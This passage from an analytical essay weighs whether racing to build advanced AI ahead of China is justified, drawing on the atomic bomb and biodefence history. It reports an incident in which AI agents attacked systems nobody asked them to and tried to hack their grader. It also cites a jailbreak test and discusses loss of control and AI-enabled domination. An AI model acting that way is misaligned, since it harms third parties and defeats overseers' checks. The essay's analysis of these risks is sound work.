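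This reply is strong as a claim about companies, but weaker as a defence of a national project. A government can take chips from several companies for one programme, pay for data centres that no investor would fund, and order its intelligence services to help. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the chance of a serious Chinese attempt is 0.9 and the chance that it succeeds is 0.5, so q is 0.45. If an American national project led the Chinese government to step in, and this raised the chance of success to 0.8, r would be 0.72. With d at 60, the provocation would add 0.27 × 60 = 16.2 to the expected harm. This would cancel most of the 18 that the United States gains by not leaving China alone with the technology, even though the Chinese companies would have tried anyway.

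The evidence so far does not show how strongly China reacts to American moves. Its five-year plan newly mentioned general AI after the American commission's report and President Trump's talk of winning. But Chinese companies had also made rapid progress in the meantime, which could have led to the same wording without American provocation. A sudden American move, such as Congress funding a national AGI project, would be a clearer test. If the Chinese government had shown no sign of planning to pool its companies' chips but did so within months of that move, the decision would be hard to attribute to commercial competition.

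## Whether building first makes it easier for others to follow

Building a technology first can help a rival get it sooner or more cheaply, even if the rival's desire for it has not changed. Premise 2 assumes that this does not happen either. In the earlier calculation, copying was enough to make building the worse choice even when the rival had a 90 per cent chance of building anyway.

### Proof that it can be done

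Until the first test in July 1945, a government that paid to develop an atomic bomb might have ended up with nothing. After Hiroshima, other governments knew that a bomb could work. Scientists also learned from the news which calculations were worth doing. Heisenberg corrected his estimate of the critical mass within a week, working only from press reports.

Something similar happened in AI in September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published little about the training and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the first proprietary model with an equal score. DeepSeek might have built such a model without o1, since other researchers were already trying related methods,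 but o1 showed that the approach was worth funding.

### Publication

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report left out the design of the bomb and most of the industrial methods, and General Groves wanted it published partly to set a limit on what scientists could say in public. But the Americans had tried several ways of producing the bomb's material because they could not tell which would work, and the report revealed which had. A Russian translation appeared early in 1946, and any engineer on the Soviet project could read it, unlike the spies' material, which only a handful of Soviet scientists could see.

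AI researchers have published much more. In 2017 a team at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The leading companies have since become more secretive, but some companies that trail them still publish. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a paper on how it trained R1, along with the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so later developers could start from R1. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

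### What spies saved the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had helped Peierls check German journals, went to Los Alamos in August 1944 and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, independently gave the Soviets information. Their first bomb was a close copy of the American one, which they knew had worked. They tested a better design of their own in 1951.

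The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in 1951 that spies had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, which makes the saving roughly two or three years.

The spies could not supply uranium or factories. The Soviets had very little uranium in 1945, and Kurchatov thought that about a hundred tons of uranium oxide captured in Germany saved them a year. They also had to build a new industry in a country that the war had wrecked. Kurchatov had his scientists repeat much of the work in the intelligence reports, partly in case the Americans had planted false information. The Soviets could not use Fuchs's description until they had enough plutonium, in 1949. Espionage may therefore have saved them less time than either estimate.

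### People and suppliers

Britain sent some of its best physicists to the Manhattan Project. In 1946 Congress banned sharing atomic secrets, even with allies, but the physicists had already taken home what they knew, and one of them, William Penney, led the design of the British bomb. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China equipment, advisers and a sample bomb. Khrushchev withheld the sample in 1959 and withdrew the advisers the next year, but China kept what it had already received and tested a bomb in 1964.

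AI researchers change employers easily. All eight researchers who wrote Google's transformer paper had left the company by 2023, most of them for start-ups. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists researchers who return to China from American companies among the American sources of Chinese capability. It also lists training environments, which are ready-made tasks for a model to practise on. A supplier that develops these for an American company can sell similar ones to a Chinese company.

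Followers still get restricted chips despite American export controls. *2028* (2026), an Anthropic policy paper on competition with China, cites the prosecution of three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, who are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia.

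### How long the followers took

| Country | Serious start | First test | Years from start to test | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941 | July 1945 | 3.8 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.2 | 14.6 |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 | 19.3 |

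The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement, especially for France, whose governments moved towards a bomb in several steps. But on these dates none of the four followers was quicker than the Americans, although all of them knew that a bomb was possible. Their economies were much smaller, and they still had to build the plants needed to make one. The long gaps in the last column mostly reflect when each government decided to build a bomb and what it could afford.

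The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with an all-out effort, excellent spies and a published guide. The bomb is therefore only moderate evidence that followers catch up quickly.

### Copying from the product

A rival can use an AI product's answers to help copy it, whereas nobody could learn to make a bomb by watching one explode. Each answer is a sample of the ability the rival wants. In distillation, the rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This avoids much of the expensive work of finding out what good answers look like. The rival still needs chips for the training, and copying alone is unlikely to produce a model better than the original.

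OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek responded that September, when Nature published its paper on R1. The company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which could include text written by those models. The company denied deliberate copying in only one stage of training, and outsiders can't check the denial without the training data.

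In May 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from its own and other American models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026) adds that the agencies called distillation itself a legitimate research technique but objected to the scale and the targeting of restricted abilities.

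Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it also asked Congress to clarify that such copying is illegal, which suggests that the law was unclear. The agencies have no product to sell, so their agreement makes the accusation somewhat more credible. But proof that the copying happened would not show how much it helped. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who say that distillation is not the only explanation for China's progress, and that Chinese companies have also become more efficient.

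### Stealing the model

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a description of the atomic bomb, and they needed four years to build one. A spy who copied an AI model's weights would have the finished product. The spy would still need chips to run it and skilled people to improve it, but would not have to train it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite RAND's scale of five security levels. A company at the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore conclude that companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing a model. They add that AI systems may increasingly supply the expertise needed to run a stolen model.

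### How far behind the followers are

To measure a lag, researchers take the follower's score on a set of tests and look up when a leading model first reached it. Most of them study open-weight models, which anyone can download and which come largely from China. Epoch AI lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies have made their own: CAISI (2026), the American centre for AI testing, and Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

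| Source | Date | What it compares with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | about 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models, cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |
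| Raschka | December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | about 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro imply a lag of two months, but CAISI also used unpublished tests, which a developer can't prepare for. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a public set of science questions, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96, but 44 per cent on an unpublished programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a shorter lag on public tests (4 to 6 months) than on private ones (8 to 10 months).

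The lag can also vary by task for a single model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, when Americans were taking comfort in estimates that they led by six to twelve months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general ranking of text models. A week later, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 had scored 32.2 per cent on a British and American test, where the top American models averaged 76.2.

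The lag also depends on when it is measured, because a model that doesn't change falls a day further behind each day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The true lag may also be longer because of unreleased American models.

DeepSeek has not kept up the pace it set with R1. Its V3.2, released in December 2025, scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 on Epoch AI's index, and V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier by CAISI's measure. Other Chinese companies have moved ahead of it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

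The best followers appear to be three to eight months behind the best released models, and further behind on the hardest unpublished tests. The general measures have shown no clear trend since late 2025.

### A short lead and an earlier date for everyone

If a rival can follow quickly, building first gives only a short lead and may let the rival get the technology years sooner. Suppose an American company would need two years to build a dangerous system, and China would follow six months later. If China would have needed six years without an American example, the company would lead by six months, and China would have the system three and a half years earlier than it otherwise would.

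A longer lag extends the American lead and reduces how much American work speeds up China. If China followed two years later instead of six months, the American lead would be two years, and China would have the system two years early rather than three and a half. But the speedup also depends heavily on how long China would take alone. If China would take three years rather than six, a six-month lag means that American work brought the Chinese date forward by only six months.

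tilmanr and Schaeffer, who favour a slower American pace, ask how large the gap between American and Chinese companies would be if the American companies slowed down. Today's lags do not settle this. Answering it requires separating what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, data and talent from what they get through American chips and models.

This is awkward for people who complain about distillation and also want to build quickly, because the two positions weaken each other. If Chinese companies depend on copying, American progress speeds them up, and they would slow down if the Americans did. If they would do nearly as well without copying, the Americans have more reason to fear falling behind, but distillation matters less than its critics say.

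Others besides China can follow too. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

### Can the first builder keep its lead?

Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones largely through smuggled or rented chips and distillation. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 if it closed off both. Anthropic also expects the lead to reinforce itself, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and their stronger models can then help build the next ones.

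Chips are a bottleneck for China, much as uranium was for the Soviets. The restrictions of November 2026 may already be having an effect. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Secrecy can also slow followers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so rivals without access can't easily distil it.

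Anthropic's forecast depends on export controls working much better than they have so far. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but by general measures the best open-weight models have been only about three to eight months behind since late 2025. Access to chips also doesn't fully explain the gap. Amazon can buy all the American chips it can afford, but its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026, much further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

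Secrecy is also harder for an AI company than it was for the Manhattan Project, which had no customers. The company pays for its next model partly by selling access to the current one, and any customer account could be used to distill that model. It could withhold its best models for longer, but it would lose revenue while competitors sold theirs. A state project could keep its models secret more easily because it wouldn't depend on sales, though it would still have to guard the weights against other states.

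## Whether it is better that "we" have it first

Even a short lead could be worth having if the leader used it well. Premise 3 holds only if D, the harm if the rival alone has the technology, is larger than d, the harm if both have it. That was easy to believe in 1939, when the alternative was Hitler with the only atomic bombs, but it is harder to judge for AI.

### The case for going first

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), from the essay series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner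 expects automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be equally decisive. He thinks the leader could disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines and shooting down its missiles.

If he is right, it matters a great deal who leads. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could turn against them. A dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army would not have to fear a coup or a revolt, and might never lose power. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead makes the AI itself safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check its systems, but one two months ahead would hardly dare to.

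Anthropic made a more recent version of the case in its May 2026 paper on competition with China. It expects a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI, rather than a race with a finish line. But it shares Aschenbrenner's fear of automated repression and his view that a close race would lead companies and governments to skip precautions. Amodei had told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he worried about a race between equally matched countries.

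Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

These figures are good evidence that some builders take more care than others to prevent misuse, but weaker evidence about who could control a superintelligence, which nobody has yet had to do. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) made the broader claim, in testimony to Congress, that AI systems reflect the societies that build them. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the company for treating such beliefs as dogma. The criticism has some force against Clark's claim, because a dictator can download or steal a model that a democracy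 built.

### Turning a lead into power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". The atomic bomb did not meet this standard, because the United States was the only country that had it for four years and still did not dominate the Soviet Union or stop the Soviets from building their own.

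Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example also leaves out the step of turning better technology into weapons. The coalition had already built its technology into tanks, aircraft and missiles, whereas a lead in AI begins as a better model. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a high test score does not produce a drone. A country also needs minerals, factories and trained engineers, and China could be behind in models but ahead in factories. If production takes longer than the rival needs to catch up, the lead is worth little. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed up production enormously, but his argument then depends on that forecast as well as the one about AI.

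Hacking is the main exception, because it needs no factories. Anthropic considers what would have happened if a Chinese company had been first to develop a model like its Mythos Preview, which can autonomously find software flaws and combine them into attacks. The Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure before anyone else had such a model. A lead of a few months would matter here, although it would fall far short of giving China world domination. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

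### Spending a lead on safety

A lead in AI development makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. In the same September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

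The United States does not currently have that much time. Parekh estimates the American lead at nine months, and most of the measured lags are shorter. Tighter export controls might produce the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, but a country that used all of it for alignment would have no lead left to pressure China with.

Others think slowing down would do less harm to the United States' position. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the country's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the work, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers and workers, so it could slow down now and still be ahead later. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. Astral Codex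 Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent.

How useful a lead is therefore depends on how long the safety work takes. If better testing is enough, a country can do it with almost no lead. If alignment takes ten more years, no available lead is long enough. A lead helps most if solving the problem takes several months or a couple of years.

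Anthropic has begun to give up some of its lead. According to Parekh, it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. But if another American company uses those weeks to overtake Anthropic, the United States as a whole has not slowed down.

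The American government looks less willing. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. In September, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump. Persuading a government to build by warning that coming second would be fatal also gives it a reason not to slow down later.

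### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the case for racing for the sake of argument. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Such an advantage would require a way to defeat nuclear retaliation and a sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions also imply three dangers.

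**War.** A state that expects to end up at America's mercy has a reason to attack American data centres before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, and reject them all:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing.
- The United States might hide the project, but it would be too large to hide.
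- The rival might expect to win, but then it would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who also expects strong incentives to strike first. He proposes offering China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. China would accept American rules on safety and proliferation in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in its affairs. But the danger of an attack comes before that point, and afterward China would have no means of making the United States keep its promise.

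The first of the three replies is too quick, however. A Chinese company could build superintelligence before its government understood the military consequences, so the United States could have a real rival that was not yet considering air strikes. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not work, and that both countries have nuclear weapons. They still think a state might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see the other side's AI improving explosively. Racing therefore carries a real risk of war, but the assumptions alone do not make war likely.

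A system this powerful would be catastrophic for its own makers if it escaped their control. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a sudden leap makes loss of control more likely, because it leaves little time to develop new safeguards and the old ones may stop working. Their argument is plausible, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

They give an example in which racing still looks rational. The United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival would build, because building carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and abstaining carries a 20 per cent risk.

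The answer changes if the aim is to protect humanity from an uncontrolled AI. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the United States builds, the chance of that disaster is 10 per cent, even if its success stops China from building. If the United States abstains, the chance is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent. Building would be safer for humanity only if China's chance of losing control exceeded 50 per cent.

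The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own country. Aschenbrenner's point about obedient robot soldiers applies to an American president or the head of a company as much as to a Chinese leader. A government could guard against this by dividing control among several bodies or requiring an AI that refuses illegal orders, but both would be harder to do well in a hurry and in secret.

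Katzke and Futerman therefore make a good case that a race to a decisive weapon is very dangerous. They do not show that abstaining is better when the rival will build regardless, because the rival could lose control of its AI too, or use it to rule as a dictatorship. That conclusion requires premise 5 to be false, and they argue that it is, because states could agree to hold back and check on each other.

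Their argument also applies less to Anthropic than to Aschenbrenner. If neither country can win the contest outright, China has less reason to attack, but falling behind China is also less of a disaster for the United States. An advocate of building first is inconsistent if they warn that a Chinese victory would be decisive but play down the risks of an American one on the grounds that AI's effects will be gradual.

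### Who "we" turn out to be

The people who build a technology may not be the ones who decide how to use it. Many of the physicists at Los Alamos had joined to stop Hitler, and Szilard's petition made no difference to the bombing of Japan.

Aschenbrenner's "we" is an alliance of democracies, but private companies are building the AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since gone public and now has outside shareholders to answer to. Governments change as well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) finds that American policy has moved away from the security measures Aschenbrenner expected in 2024, towards commercial deals and looser export controls.

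Aschenbrenner's best reason for preferring democracies is that they can correct their mistakes. He writes that he does not know what the right values are, so he puts his faith in experiment and competition. This is a strong reason to fear a permanent dictatorship, but it is also a reason to fear a permanent American monopoly, which would end much of that competition. His reasoning supports preventing anyone from dominating the world better than it supports having the United States dominate it.

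### A weapon that may not obey

The harm a nuclear weapon does depends mainly on who has it, because apart from accidents it does what its owner orders, but an AI system may act against its owner's wishes. In his September essay, Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

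Bauschard accuses Amodei of forgetting this when he discusses China and treating AI as an obedient tool of the state. That is not quite fair, since in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns both that Chinese projects may lose control and that they may succeed and dominate democracies. But he also says there that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, even though the incident he describes happened at an American company.

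The AI researcher Katja Grace, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, compares the situation to rival cities racing to haul wooden horses through their own gates, each trying to get its horse in before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Her point is that people can race even when they have nothing to gain from it. A city can infer from a neighbour's haste that the neighbour wants its horse, but not what is inside the city's own horse.

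The Trojan horse comparison is too reassuring in one respect, because the horse destroyed only the city that took it in, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone. Those who decline to build one are still in danger from a rival's. That is a good reason to try to stop the rival, but not a reason to build a second one.

The symbols D and d show how much this matters. In the original example D was 100 and d was 60, so having the technology ourselves removed 40 per cent of the harm. Now suppose that a share u of D comes from AI that nobody controls, and that having our own AI does nothing to reduce this part. Then

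d = uD + 0.6(1 − u)D, so D − d = 0.4(1 − u)D.

The other values in the table are the same as before: q = 0.9 (the chance that the rival builds if we abstain), r = 0.95 and c = 20.

| Share of harm from uncontrolled AI (u) | d | D − d | Expected loss from building | Expected loss from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 77 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 30 | 86.5 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 96 | 90 |
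| 0.8 | 92 | 8 | 107.4 | 90 |

Once u passes about a third, abstaining is the better choice even though the rival will probably build. The table is also biased towards building, because it keeps c at 20 even though our own AI could escape too. If two programmes each had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one did would be 19 per cent.

### Can a careful builder lower the shared harm?

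Amodei replies in his November essay that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what the models are doing, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He also expects other companies to adopt the safety methods that a careful company publishes.

If a careful company only makes its own AI safer, it lowers c. To lower d as well, it has to make the rival's AI safer or limit the damage it can do. Suppose u is 0.5, and the company's methods spread widely enough to cut the harm from uncontrolled AI from 50 to 20 when both sides build. Then d falls from 80 to 50, and the expected loss from building falls from 96 to 67.5, well below the 90 for abstaining. So premise 3 can still hold even if AI is hard to control, as long as the careful builder's methods reach the rival.

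Amodei says that these methods do spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may work well among American companies that compete for the same people. It is less likely to work on Chinese companies, which are the rivals the argument is about. The methods seem to have spread least to them so far, since Anthropic itself reports that Chinese researchers are increasingly concerned about safety but that their companies' practices are still not as good as those of American companies.

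The benefit also counts in favour of building only if the company needed its own frontier model to develop the methods. Amodei has some evidence that it did. He says that researchers could not learn much about alignment from the models of 2023 because they were too weak, but can learn a lot from current ones. He also thinks a company can influence others more if it leads, but admits that leading speeds up the whole field.

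Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But the company would have to reach that conclusion while its income depended on building AI, and its competitors could carry on.

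## Building a dangerous capability in order to defend against it

Some builders want a dangerous technology only to learn how to resist a rival's copy. A laboratory might recreate an enemy's germ to test a vaccine, or a company might use a model that can break into computers to find weak points before attackers do. In the earlier calculation, d is the harm if both sides have the technology. These builders promise that d will fall by much more than the harm their own programme adds.

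This defensive version of the argument needs more than the five premises. It requires that defenders cannot develop the defence without first building the dangerous capability, that their version is similar enough to the rival's for the defence to work against both, and that they can deploy the defence before the rival attacks. The work also must not leak to people who would misuse it, or look to other countries like preparation for an attack.

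Leaks matter most when the feared attacker is weak. Suppose a defence removes four-fifths of the harm, so that D is 100 and d is 20, and the programme does no other harm. Building the capability then reduces the expected harm only if it makes the attacker less than five times as likely to get the weapon. A terrorist group with a 1 in 1,000 chance of engineering a germ alone reaches that limit if leaks raise its chance to 1 in 200, but a state that already has a 90 per cent chance can't become much more likely to succeed.

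### The American projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American projects on biological weapons. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, describes what each was for:

- **Clear Vision:** the CIA paid a contractor to rebuild and test a small Soviet-designed germ bomb.
- **Bacchus:** a Pentagon agency set up a mock production plant to see whether somebody could make a germ weapon with equipment on open sale.
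- **Jefferson:** military intelligence planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

Jefferson had the best claim to be defensive, because the strain already existed, Russia refused to share it, and nobody could test the vaccine against it without a sample. Bacchus tested part of premise 1, namely whether a group without a state's resources could build such a weapon. Clear Vision is harder to defend, because it is less obvious which protective measure required a working copy of the bomb.

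The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows members to keep germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Bush administration said that all three projects complied because their intent was defensive. Several legal scholars replied that the convention makes no such exception for weapons and delivery equipment. Otherwise, they argued, a country could cheat by collecting every part of a biological weapon and calling it research. On their reading, Clear Vision broke the treaty whatever the CIA intended. The government could answer that the treaty bans equipment designed for "hostile purposes", and that a test copy has no such purpose.

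Secrecy made the defensive intent harder to believe. The United States had long presented its annual declarations to other treaty members as a model, but it left the projects out of them. Tucker thinks Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same work in secret. Some classified projects in the 1990s went ahead without the full knowledge of the White House's National Security Council staff, so foreign governments had little reason to trust that anyone was overseeing the work.

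The projects may also have led the United States to give up a better option. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) says that few states had expected it to reject the negotiations as well as the text. According to Tucker, one reason for the rejection was the fear that inspectors would expose classified threat research.

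### Inventing a threat that nobody has yet

The government requested $7.6 billion for civilian biodefence in 2005, up from $414 million at the time of the 2001 attacks. Some of the work was planned for a new centre at Fort Detrick, the army's biological research base in Maryland. In February 2004 the centre's deputy director outlined studies in 16 areas, including the genetic engineering of pathogens. In *Biodefense crossing the line*, Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004) warned that such a programme could amount to developing weapons under the name of threat assessment. James Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, and Richard Spertzel had worked at the army's biodefence laboratory and for the United Nations commission on Iraq's weapons.

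Colonel Gerald Parker, an official responsible for the research, replied that the centre would enhance germs only if it had validated information that somebody else might have done so, and not for "what-if" studies. This is a sensible limit, and Tucker accepts something close to it. He would let the president authorise tests of drugs and vaccines against engineered germs that other countries already have, but would renounce making new ones.

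An invented germ is less useful for defense because nobody can reliably predict which germ a rival would choose. Analysts tend to assume that the rival will approach the problem as they would, an assumption that also led the Americans to overestimate Soviet missiles. If the analysts guess wrong, the vaccine will have been designed for a germ that only their own laboratory has.

The feared attackers were also weak. Tucker found that al-Qaeda's known efforts were rudimentary, and *Bioweapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Leitenberg considered the threat of catastrophic bioterrorism grossly exaggerated. The calculation about leaks therefore applies fully. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender worked inside the defensive programme, as a scientist at the army's biodefence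 laboratory, although a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it.

Much of biodefence doesn't require creating a new threat. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* lists detectors, air filters, decontamination and disease surveillance as clearly defensive work. Tucker adds drugs that work against many germs, and factories that can produce a treatment soon after a new disease appears. These also protect against natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if no attack comes.

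### Enhanced pathogens and mirror bacteria

Supporters of research on enhanced pathogens often worry about what might evolve naturally, rather than what a rival might build. In 2011 two laboratories, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Supporters argued that such a virus might evolve anyway, and that studying one would help health officials recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics replied that officials could do most of this without creating the virus, and that an accident could start the pandemic the work was meant to prevent.

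American policy has changed repeatedly since then. A government advisory board first asked journals to leave out details of the two studies, then supported publication in 2012. The government paused funding for some research of this kind in 2014 and resumed it in 2017 with a special review for each project. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research."

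Much of the dispute is about premise 4. In 2014 the public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year of such work. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch study, calculated a vastly smaller risk and said that Lipsitch and Inglesby had ignored his laboratory's extra precautions. The estimates are so far apart that the two sides can reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetic error. When the research is meant to defend against natural outbreaks, there is no opponent who might steal the results or feel provoked by them, but people who want to cause harm could still read them.

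Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. In December 2024, before anyone could make such bacteria, 38 scientists wrote in the journal Science that nobody should create them unless strong new evidence showed that they were safe. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells themselves. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise the bacteria, which might then spread through people, animals and plants. They did not object to research on mirror molecules, which could lead to new medicines.

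The scientists considered possible countermeasures and doubted that any could protect whole ecosystems. Creating mirror bacteria early to study them would therefore have brought the danger forward without offering an adequate defence. Waiting also had little downside, because they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and nobody knew of a state that was trying to make one. A state could still try later, but if the few laboratories with the relevant skills hold back, it would have to do more of the groundwork alone. Their restraint can therefore lower q, the chance that anybody else succeeds.

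### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

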